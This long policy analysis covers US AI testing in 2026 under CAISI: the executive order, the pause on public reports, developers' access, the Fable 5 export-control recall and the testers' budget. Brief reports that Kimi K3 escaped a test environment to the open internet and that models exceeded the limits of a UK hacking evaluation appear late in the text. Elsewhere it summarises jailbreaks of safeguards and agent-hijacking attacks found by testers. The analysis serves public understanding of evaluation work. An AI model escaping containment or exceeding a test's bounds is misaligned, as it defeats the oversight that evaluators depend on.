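The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, is mostly about defending computer systems. Only its third section deals with testing. That section gave three agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers to share their most capable models.

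| Agency or official | Role in testing under the order |
|---|---|
| Treasury, NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Design the classified tests and the framework |
| Director of the NSA | Decides which models the framework covers |
| National cyber director and the president's science adviser | Advise on the design and on which models to cover |
| Director of NIST | Advises on the design, on behalf of the commerce secretary |
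| CAISI | Not mentioned |

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability passes a threshold that the agencies set. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

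The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be long before the public does. The government would test a model like Mythos Preview, which only selected organizations received, before even that limited release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered one week would still be taking part.

The order did not abolish any of CAISI's tasks. Lutnick's June 2025 instruction that CAISI lead unclassified tests still stood, and the classified process covers only hacking, so CAISI kept its work on biological and chemical weapons. But the order gave other agencies the lead on hacking, the danger that worried officials most. NIST's director has a say in designing the tests, but the NSA does not have to consult the director when it decides which models to cover.

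Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. NIST's May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, supports their complaint. The agreements it describes allow testing in classified environments and let experts from across the government take part, so CAISI could already draw on the NSA's knowledge without giving up control of the tests.

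In June the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, pointed out that CISA, one of the three new lead agencies, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials under Trump. It had no Senate-confirmed leader, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by a further $700 million. The order directed the government's human resources agency to expand its hiring of cybersecurity specialists but included no new money for testing.

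### A voluntary review with some pressure behind it

The review is voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on testing authorizes a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Some accounts wrongly describe the review as compulsory. The summary of Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime Of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the process voluntary but in the same sentence describes it as "requiring developers to submit their systems" 30 days before public deployment, a requirement the order does not contain.

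Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* correctly describes the framework as legally voluntary, but argues that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer attention from national security officials.

Developers soon had reason to take that risk seriously. Ten days after Trump signed the order, government restrictions led Anthropic to disable two new models, which Sy and Hudgins's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* called an unprecedented move. The restrictions were not based on the new framework, which the agencies were still designing. But a developer deciding whether to volunteer a model now knew that the government had other ways to limit it.

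### The pause on public reports

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's 9 June report, which relied on unnamed sources. According to this summary, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. CAISI would still evaluate models internally and work with other agencies.

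According to the Journal, the reason was national security. Officials increasingly feared that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The White House did not give this reason publicly. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

The order does not explain the pause. It classifies the new tests of hacking ability, but it does not require any agency to withhold unclassified results, and it does not mention biology. Officials may have wanted time to decide which findings were too dangerous to publish. The Journal described the order as a win for Bessent and Cairncross, so officials may also have wanted to stop CAISI from competing with the new testers. Both motives may have played a part, and the public evidence does not show which mattered more.

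### How much CAISI had been publishing

Some critics of the pause overstated what the public had lost. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) credits CAISI with a "public track record of more than forty evaluations". The number comes from NIST's announcement of 5 May, which says only that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that developers had not yet released.

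Only five public reports on particular models are known from before the pause. US AISI and its British partner published two of them in late 2024, on their joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The other three are about Chinese models. The number of reports is not directly comparable to NIST's number of evaluations, because one report can cover several models and NIST did not explain how it counted evaluations. Even so, CAISI was clearly keeping most of its results private before anyone told it to.

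No detailed CAISI report on an American model had appeared since December 2024, so the pause cannot have ended such reports, but it made a new one less likely. The British institute had published findings on Mythos Preview, but no equivalent American report is known.

### What came out afterwards

CAISI's reports on Chinese models resumed in July. The table shows what each one covered.

| Published | Chinese models tested | Ability | Resistance to misuse or hijacking | Political censorship | Cost |
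|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| *9 June 2026* | *Journal reveals the pause* | | | | |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Hacking only | Briefly | No | No |

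The GLM-5.2 report came out 11 weeks after the one on DeepSeek V4. That gap was not unusually long, since CAISI had earlier gone 20 weeks between reports without any known order to stop. Either officials lifted the pause within about five weeks or they never meant it to cover Chinese models, but no one has said publicly which.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, covers security and safeguards, which the DeepSeek V4 evaluation had left out. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, it was closer to the frontier and roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

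CAISI's report also gave hacking scores for American models, including Mythos Preview, although officials had reportedly paused publication a month earlier because of models like Mythos. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how close the model comes to turning it into a working attack. Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41%, Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. The American models ran with some of their protections switched off so that refusals would not hide their abilities.

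CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when testers added a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI graded whether the answers complied and how detailed they were, but not whether they were correct, so it could report that the safeguard was weak without revealing which answers would work.

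Some of the findings were favorable to Z.ai. CAISI tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking an AI agent, chose the best for each situation, and never succeeded against GLM-5.2. The model also seemed to resist longer than other open-weight models against attacks that CAISI's software adapted to it, though not as long as the American models.

The second July report was much narrower, covering only hacking. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared between those dates.

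The institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts. The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route in, so the result shows that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly protected systems once it has a foothold.

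The institutes said they had run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. This is plausible, since CAISI had run GLM-5.2 on servers it rented and probably couldn't do the same with Kimi K3 until Moonshot released the weights. But the assessment still covered only hacking when the institutes updated it on 12 August, after the weights were due to be released.

### Khanna's letter on censorship findings

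The next day Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that covers competition with China, wrote to Lutnick to complain that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He quoted the AI Action Plan, which told CAISI to research this subject and publish evaluations "as appropriate".

He was right that the censorship findings had disappeared, but they disappeared before the June pause, so the pause cannot have caused the change. The last report to include them was CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4, published on 1 May, left them out. CAISI has not publicly explained the change. Political pressure from the White House is not an obvious explanation either, because censorship was the finding that best suited the administration's case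 against Chinese AI.

The public lost useful information when CAISI left the results out. The December evaluation found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in CAISI's test when users asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. An American company testing the model in English could easily have missed this. The phrase "as appropriate" in the Action Plan leaves publication to officials' judgment, so CAISI did not clearly break its instructions.

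Khanna also asked for the reasons behind the pause, the removal of the May announcement and the loss of both directors. He wanted answers by 1 September, but no public reply is known. In one question he assumes that the White House ousted Chris Fall, although he says earlier in the letter that Fall resigned. His other main concern was Kimi K3. He cited reports that it had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet in August, and argued that CAISI should not be without a director at such a time.

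### Budd's case for publishing

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, had objected to the pause in a letter dated 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He sent copies to Bessent, Lutnick, Wiles and the heads of the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security, who together had most of the power to change the decision.

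Budd praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that adversaries might steal American technology or corrupt the data that models learn from. But he thought CAISI did a different job, because it published findings that helped companies and independent researchers build better tests, and it warned businesses away from insecure Chinese products in its reports on DeepSeek. He asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible".

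This was a modest request from a member of the president's party, and it was based on the administration's own goal of beating China. It is most persuasive for open-weight Chinese models, because outsiders can run similar tests on them and withholding CAISI's results would keep little from an attacker. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report three weeks later, but only the timing suggests that his letter made a difference.

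Budd also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share classified assessments with developers and researchers. The wording is unclear, because the order mentions sharing "as appropriate" and then gives the director "such a determination", which more naturally refers to deciding which models to cover. If Budd's reading is correct, the NSA also controls how much outside researchers can learn from the new tests.

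### Super Intelligence

In the autumn Trump ordered the government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence", and CAISI became CAISSI. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but Trump uses it for AI in general, so the new name does not mean that the centre has started to study something new. Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one is not known to have come with a list of tasks.

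Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force. Gizmodo reported in October that he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The force is set to last 120 days, so it would end early in 2027 unless he extends it. Putting an intelligence chief in charge fits the direction of the June order, but any role the force has in testing models is not public.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in the article published by ABC News, that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who remained anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said that Trump had established the force and had asked his science and technology council, which Sacks had joined, for a report on the risks.

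The article does not name the office, but it matters which one it is. Kratsios, who runs the science office, has championed research on evaluating models, whereas Cairncross helped impose the pause on CAISI's reports. If the office is part of Clayton's force, the arrangement could lapse within months.

Officially, CAISI's staff still answer to Raman at NIST. An informal request doesn't change that, but it gives them a second set of superiors. Without written terms, staff may not know whose instructions to follow if the two disagree, or whether the White House may see a finding before Raman does.

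The Associated Press also wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That claim needs qualifying, because the two July reports appeared after the pause had become public. However, no CAISI or CAISSI report on a model is known to have appeared after the August update. The article came 15 weeks after the Kimi K3 report, a shorter gap than the one in early 2026, so the lack of new reports would be weak evidence on its own that publication had stopped.

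### Secrecy and central control

Some secrecy is justified. A report explaining how testers got a model to help with a virus would help others do the same. Private test questions lose their value if developers can train on them. Companies may also share more about unreleased models if they trust the government not to reveal trade secrets.

But these reasons support withholding particular details, which the testers already knew how to do. In 2024 UK AISI published its hacking results and withheld its biology results. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gave scores from PortBench, the agency's private programming test, without releasing the tasks.

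Scores can also help attackers. Criminals could learn from the July reports which two free models were best at hacking, and that neither would refuse to build an attack. But companies that had to defend themselves could learn of the threat from the same reports, and criminals could have found out the same things by trying the models.

The security agencies can contribute knowledge that CAISI lacks. The NSA knows how real attacks work and which weaknesses foreign governments are using, and much of this knowledge is classified. Its experts may recognize a dangerous ability that a public benchmark misses. But they had already helped test o1 in 2024, so this is a better argument for cooperation than for giving the NSA control.

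Being close to the White House could give the centre more influence. Some people told the Associated Press that it might bring more prominence and perhaps funding. With the president's backing, the centre could get quicker answers from other agencies, and companies might take its warnings more seriously. These benefits remain speculative. No one has reported that the centre has received extra money under the new arrangement, and Congress sets agencies' budgets.

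### Openness and distance

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes, and the published evaluations have contained some. Readers of the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation could see that its claim about cost was based on a single American model. The two July reports gave GLM-5.2 different scores on ExploitBench, 21% and then 24%. The gap is small and may have a simple explanation, but few people could have asked about it if both reports had been classified.

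Publishing its work also helps the centre's reputation. Budd noted that CAISI had become a trusted resource for American developers. Foreign governments and companies have less reason to trust unpublished tests, especially when an agency that spies on other countries helps run them. Researchers who care about their scientific standing may be reluctant to join a body that cannot publish.

Critics of the reporting line told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and the GLM-5.2 report is some evidence that it has not, because it contained findings that suited neither American companies nor the administration's message about China. But CAISI published it before anyone reported the informal arrangement. If the White House now asked CAISI to drop such a finding, outsiders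 would probably not find out.

There is therefore a good case for keeping specific methods and test questions secret, but a weak one for a general halt on reports. Central control is harder to judge, because Britain also moved its testers to the centre of government in 2026, with less obvious harm. Burnham's government announced the move and left a named minister responsible for the institute, which kept publishing technical work. CAISSI's new line to the White House became public only because two former officials described it to a reporter.

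## Whether developers kept giving access

The pause on public reports and the new line to the White House changed what CAISI could do with its findings. But CAISI needs the companies' cooperation to have any findings, because they can refuse to let it test an unreleased model. Outsiders have to infer how much a company trusts the testers from actions they can only sometimes see, such as signing and renewing agreements, handing over models before release or with the safeguards removed, giving staff time to help, letting the testers publish, and fixing the flaws they find.

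A signed agreement is the weakest of these signs of continued access because it requires little of the company. Handing over a model without safeguards is a stronger sign, since a leak could do real harm. Giving testers staff time is also good evidence, because the engineers who understand a new model best are usually busy finishing it.

A company has four main reasons to withhold access. Testers might leak its secrets, and officials might use a damaging finding against it. The government might also change the rules after the company has planned a release around them, or treat a rival more gently.

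### What OpenAI and Anthropic shared in 2025

The agreements that US AISI signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 continued after the institute was renamed CAISI. On 12 September 2025 both companies published accounts of their work with CAISI and UK AISI. These accounts contain the best public evidence of how the testing worked.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for a user. CAISI received early access and learned how the system was built, then attacked the version that OpenAI released in July. It found two previously unknown security flaws that, under some conditions, could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in.

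CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. Its testers then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack on the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. The testers had used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day of hearing about them.

This exchange took place weeks after Lutnick had renamed the institute and complained about safety standards, so neither action had stopped it. But cooperation was easy in this case, because any company wants to know if strangers can take over its customers' sessions, and the repair was quick. A finding that required OpenAI to delay a release would have been a much harder test of its willingness to cooperate.

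Anthropic gave more extensive access. According to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to get harmful answers from its models. They did some of this testing on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic gave them models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, internal documents about its safeguards and their known weaknesses, and direct access to the filters' scores. At critical times, its staff were in touch with the testers daily.

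The testers found several ways past the filters. Anthropic patched some of them, and it restructured its safeguards in response to one jailbreak because a patch would have left similar attacks open. Anthropic does not say which institute found which flaw, so CAISI's contribution is unclear.

Both companies had an interest in looking cooperative, and they chose what to disclose. But UK AISI welcomed the two posts the same day, so it evidently accepted their description of its role as fair.

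### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced agreements with three more companies: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements covered testing before release, later assessments and related research. NIST said that developers "frequently" gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that the agreements were flexible enough to keep up with new developments in AI.

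A Commerce Department spokesperson said that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The new terms reflected Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Renewal is better evidence of trust than an old memorandum left in place, because both companies could have left when the terms were updated. Anthropic's agreement was in force even though the company was in court with the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk.

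Meta, which also builds advanced models, was the most obvious company missing from the agreements NIST announced. The reason is not public. NIST summarized the agreements without publishing their texts, so outsiders can't tell how early a company has to provide a model or whether it can turn down a particular test.

Rozen reported for Reuters on 11 May that the announcement had disappeared from NIST's website. NIST had also sent the text out in an email bulletin, so the disappearance hid very little. It mattered more as a signal about CAISI's standing.

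In late summer, Gold's CNN report *‘It feels like early COVID’* cited unnamed sources who said the White House had asked for the removal because the announcement would conflict with the order Trump planned to sign. This explanation is plausible because the announcement presented CAISI as already doing the work that security officials wanted the intelligence agencies to do.

Gold also reported that officials told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings between agencies. The Wall Street Journal described a looser restriction, under which CAISI could still work with other agencies. A complete ban cannot have lasted long, since CAISI's director took part in technical talks with other officials in June and the centre published two reports in July.

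There is no sign that Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI asked for the page to be removed or withdrew afterward. But within days of their public commitment to CAISI, the White House made CAISI retract its announcement. A company planning its next release had reason to wonder whether it was dealing with the right part of the government.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work.

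Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had approved the release. That claim comes from only one side, and no law required such approval.

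Researchers at Amazon, which provides much of Anthropic's computing power, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report, and Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access to either model, with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy seen by Bloomberg. Lutnick cited export-control laws on civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why these models needed restricting. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable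 way to check users' nationality immediately.

The company obeyed but argued that the jailbreak was too minor to justify a recall. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration code, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it had some outside support. AP (2026) reported that Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said he found no risk that other public models did not also pose.

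The administration blamed the export controls on Anthropic's conduct. A senior official says in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company was unwilling to address the government's concerns and that the experience created a lack of trust. If so, the seriousness of the jailbreak may have mattered less than how Anthropic responded to it. Outsiders cannot check this account because the official was anonymous and the government has not published a technical finding.

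On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that the talks had made "significant progress" and that suitable safeguards were in place. All the approved organizations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

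By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often, so the settlement inconvenienced ordinary users too.

### What CAISI's tests changed

CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to restrict Fable 5. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI had apparently tested the model only days before it went offline. Officials briefed Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, on the model's abilities, and he later held technical meetings with Anthropic. But the article describes CAISI's involvement as peripheral and attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to Trump, including Bessent, Wiles, Sacks and several business leaders.

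CAISI may have helped more with getting the controls lifted. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had judged both the old and new safeguards favourably, but CAISI has not published that judgment, so the company is the only source for it. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Commerce Department's own specialists thought well of the safeguards that were in place when the department imposed its controls.

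Anthropic let the government test Fable 5, but the model was still recalled three days after launch. Refusing the test would not have prevented the recall, because the complaint came from Amazon's researchers. The case therefore gives developers little reason to deny CAISI access, but it also weakens the argument that early testing makes a release more predictable.

There is no evidence that the Commerce Department used anything CAISI had found against Anthropic. A company that gives CAISI an unprotected model could still reasonably fear that the department's export-control officials might use the results against it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which imposed the controls, is also part of the department, and CAISI has to coordinate with it.

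Anthropic responded partly by starting to draft a scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The scale has four measures: how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Judging by Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure. A common scale could make the government's reactions easier to predict, but only if officials agreed to use it. The companies that wrote it would also have an interest in keeping the threshold for action high.

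### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI faced a milder restriction two weeks after the Fable 5 order. It had shown the government its plans for GPT-5.6, and officials asked it to start with a small group of customers. OpenAI agreed under protest and announced a limited preview on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems and others. OpenAI said it accepted the limits because it expected them to lead to a wider release within weeks.

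AP reported that the administration had approved roughly 20 customers. OpenAI said only that it had shared the participants' names with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had discussed the release with Lutnick two days before the announcement.

The public release came on 9 July, after the administration approved it. Quartz (2026) reported that federal agencies had evaluated the model in the meantime, but public accounts do not say which agencies these were. Transformer describes CAISI's part in this decision as peripheral too.

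| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| **Timing** | Three days after release | Before release |
| **Form of the restriction** | Licence requirement under export-control law | Request |
| **Stated penalties** | Criminal and civil | None |
| **Who could use the model** | Nobody at first; selected US organizations got Mythos 5 after two weeks | About 20 customers |
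| **Length** | 18 days | 13 days |
| **CAISI's known role** | Tested Fable 5 and its safeguards; director joined technical talks | None made public |

OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but the circumstances made the request hard to distinguish from an instruction. Ten days earlier, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had warned that developers who went ahead without the government's approval knew they could face legal and financial retaliation. OpenAI had also just seen a competitor lose its main product overnight.

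The two cases provide mixed evidence of favouritism. Anthropic claimed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could reproduce what Amazon had found, yet the government took no action against that model. But OpenAI soon faced restrictions too. OpenAI may have received a request instead of an order because it had better relations with the administration, or because its model was not yet on the market, so there was nothing to recall. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman working on a bipartisan AI bill, complained to AP that officials were deciding "company by company" without any law or process.

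### The questions from Congress

Members of Congress wanted to know what rules the administration was following. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, House members called the order a significant new use of export-control powers that raised questions for the whole AI industry (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

Five Democratic senators sent a broader set of questions in a letter on 3 August to Lutnick, Bessent, Wiles and three other senior officials (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked what standards the administration uses to restrict a model, under what legal authority it does so, and which agencies evaluate the risks. They listed CAISI among the agencies whose roles they wanted explained.

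Several of the nine questions concern fears that could make a developer withhold access. The senators asked how the government would protect confidential business information, and whether a company would receive notice, a chance to present technical evidence and a way to appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish a single jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, so that developers with similar models received similar treatment.

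The senators also asked what law allowed officials to demand, even informally, that a company facing a possible export control change its model, and how the government recorded such demands. Without a record, outsiders cannot tell whether a company improved its model voluntarily or to avoid a penalty.

The senators gave the administration 30 days to reply. Besides unfairness to companies, they worried that sudden restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models. They noted that shares in a Chinese AI lab had roughly doubled after the Fable 5 order, but offered no evidence that the order caused the rise.

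Isaac Harris, who runs a nonprofit on AI and national security, was more hopeful. When the controls ended, he told Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman that there now seemed to be a process for setting standards for American models. But weeks later, according to Gold, the companies were still unsure which models the government's voluntary reviews would cover.

### Did the British get more?

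UK AISI is a useful comparison because it tests many of the same models as CAISI. If companies had lost confidence in CAISI in particular, they might have withheld access from it that they still gave UK AISI.

OpenAI's 2025 account seems at first to support this. From May of that year, UK AISI tested OpenAI's defences against biological misuse. It had access to unreleased prototypes, models without some of their usual guardrails, and the private reasoning of the systems that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off selected protections so the testers could examine the others separately. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. The account describes CAISI's access much more briefly.

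But CAISI and UK AISI were doing different jobs. CAISI was attacking a finished product as a hacker would, while UK AISI was helping to improve a layered set of safeguards, which requires seeing each layer. OpenAI does not say that it refused CAISI anything, and Anthropic described the access it gave the two institutes in the same terms. There is therefore no public case of a company giving UK AISI something that it denied to CAISI.

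Transformer found a more worrying difference in 2026. The safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have had worse access, but it also had far fewer staff and may have concentrated on measuring abilities rather than breaking safeguards. It could also have reported flaws that the companies left out, especially after officials told it to stop publishing. The documents are not enough to determine which explanation is right, because the companies write them.

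The main threat to British access in 2026 came from the American government. Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals everywhere, and he made no public exception for allied governments. As worded, it required Anthropic to get an American licence before British testers could use the models whose safeguards they had examined before launch. The partial release of 26 June did not help them because it covered only American organizations.

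UK AISI kept its access to other models. On 25 July it began a routine hacking evaluation that included models from OpenAI and another company. In some cases the models went beyond the limits of the test, and the institute told OpenAI on 3 August. A company that wanted to end outside testing could have used the incident as an excuse, but OpenAI said in its account of the incident that it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation and would bring national institutes and other developers together to make such tests safer.

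### Trust and pressure

Developers still spoke well of CAISI itself. OpenAI called the American and British testers' expertise "critical" to the improvements it had made, and Anthropic urged other companies to work with them. Gold reported that much of the industry wanted CAISI to be its main contact in government, particularly for testing and standards. OpenAI had made a similar request in 2025.

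This support is partly self-interested. CAISI works by agreement and cannot block a release, so developers are more comfortable working with it than with an intelligence agency or an export-control office. But some of the support comes from people who have left the industry. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that CAISI was essential for tests that only a government can do properly, such as checking whether a model knows classified information and might reveal it. He thought the government had not made full use of CAISI.

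Developers seem to have cooperated mostly willingly up to May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic shared sensitive material in 2025, when nobody was publicly threatening to restrict their models, and then renewed their agreements. For Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, there is little evidence beyond their signatures and NIST's general statement about what developers provide.

The evidence after the Fable 5 order is harder to interpret. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic made what is, on paper, the most generous offer any developer has made to American testers. It promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, technical staff to work beside the evaluators, and significant computing power for testing and research. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly.

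The offer was also part of the settlement. Thomas and colleagues saw the letter in which Lutnick ended the controls, and it records Anthropic's agreement to work with the government on these two models and future ones. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments. The offer is therefore poor evidence of trust, even if Anthropic would have offered much of the same access anyway. The company had provided similar access in 2025, and says its new commitments build on nearly two years of joint work.

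It is also uncertain whether CAISI will benefit, because Anthropic promised the access to "designated government partners", which could equally mean the National Security Agency.

Anthropic's statements from that month suggest that it trusted the testers more than the officials above them. It called the order a misunderstanding and said the process had not been transparent or fair, but it cited CAISI's researchers in its defence. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with clear rules, so its complaint was about how officials had used their power.

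If companies lost trust in Washington, it would be hard to see from outside. They would be unlikely to cancel an agreement, because that would attract the attention they wanted to avoid. They could instead send a model a week later than before, provide a version with more of its safeguards in place, or take longer to answer the testers' questions. CAISI's staff might be the only people in government who noticed.

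## Money and legal footing

Congress decides each year how much American testers can spend on using whatever access companies choose to give them. This budget has been about $10 million a year since 2024. Congress has never passed a law requiring the testing body to exist, so the budget is also the main way lawmakers can influence it.

### The yearly cycle

The federal fiscal year runs from October to September, so fiscal 2026 began on 1 October 2025. NIST sends its request to the Commerce Department, which sends its own to the White House budget office, and the president then submits a budget to Congress. Committees in the House and Senate each draft a spending bill. Congress settles the differences and the president signs the result.

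*NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), shows that the agency's budget years overlap. In June 2026, NIST was spending its 2026 money, waiting for Congress to settle its 2027 budget and preparing its request for 2028.

Congress often passes spending laws late. Trump signed the 2026 spending law for the Commerce Department on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate, White House is Next* (2026). Until a spending law is in place, agencies depend on a stopgap law called a continuing resolution, which usually lets them keep spending at about the previous year's rate but not start new programmes. Agencies operated under a continuing resolution for all of fiscal 2025.

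Fiscal 2027 also began under a stopgap spending law. Trump signed it on 2 September, and it keeps funding largely at 2026 levels until 11 December 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its draft for the Commerce Department until 12 November. As the deadline approached, a senior Democratic senator said Congress had still not agreed on total spending, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*.

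If Congress passes neither a full budget nor a stopgap, agencies that depend on annual funding have to shut down and send most staff home. This happened for 43 days from 1 October 2025. There is no known public account of how the shutdown affected CAISI. It published its first DeepSeek evaluation the day before the shutdown began and its next report on 12 December, about a month after the government reopened. The gap could reflect an interruption, but CAISI has gone longer between reports when the government was open.

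### Four years of figures

The table gives sums in millions of dollars. Every column except the last covers all of NIST, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Fiscal year | President's request | House draft | Senate draft | Enacted | Part for US AISI or CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | – | – | – | 10 |
| 2025 | – | – | – | 1,157 (stopgap) | 10 |
| 2026 | About 832 | 1,280 | 1,600 | 1,847 | Up to 10 |
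| 2027 | 854 | 1,300 | – | Not yet | 27 (requested) |

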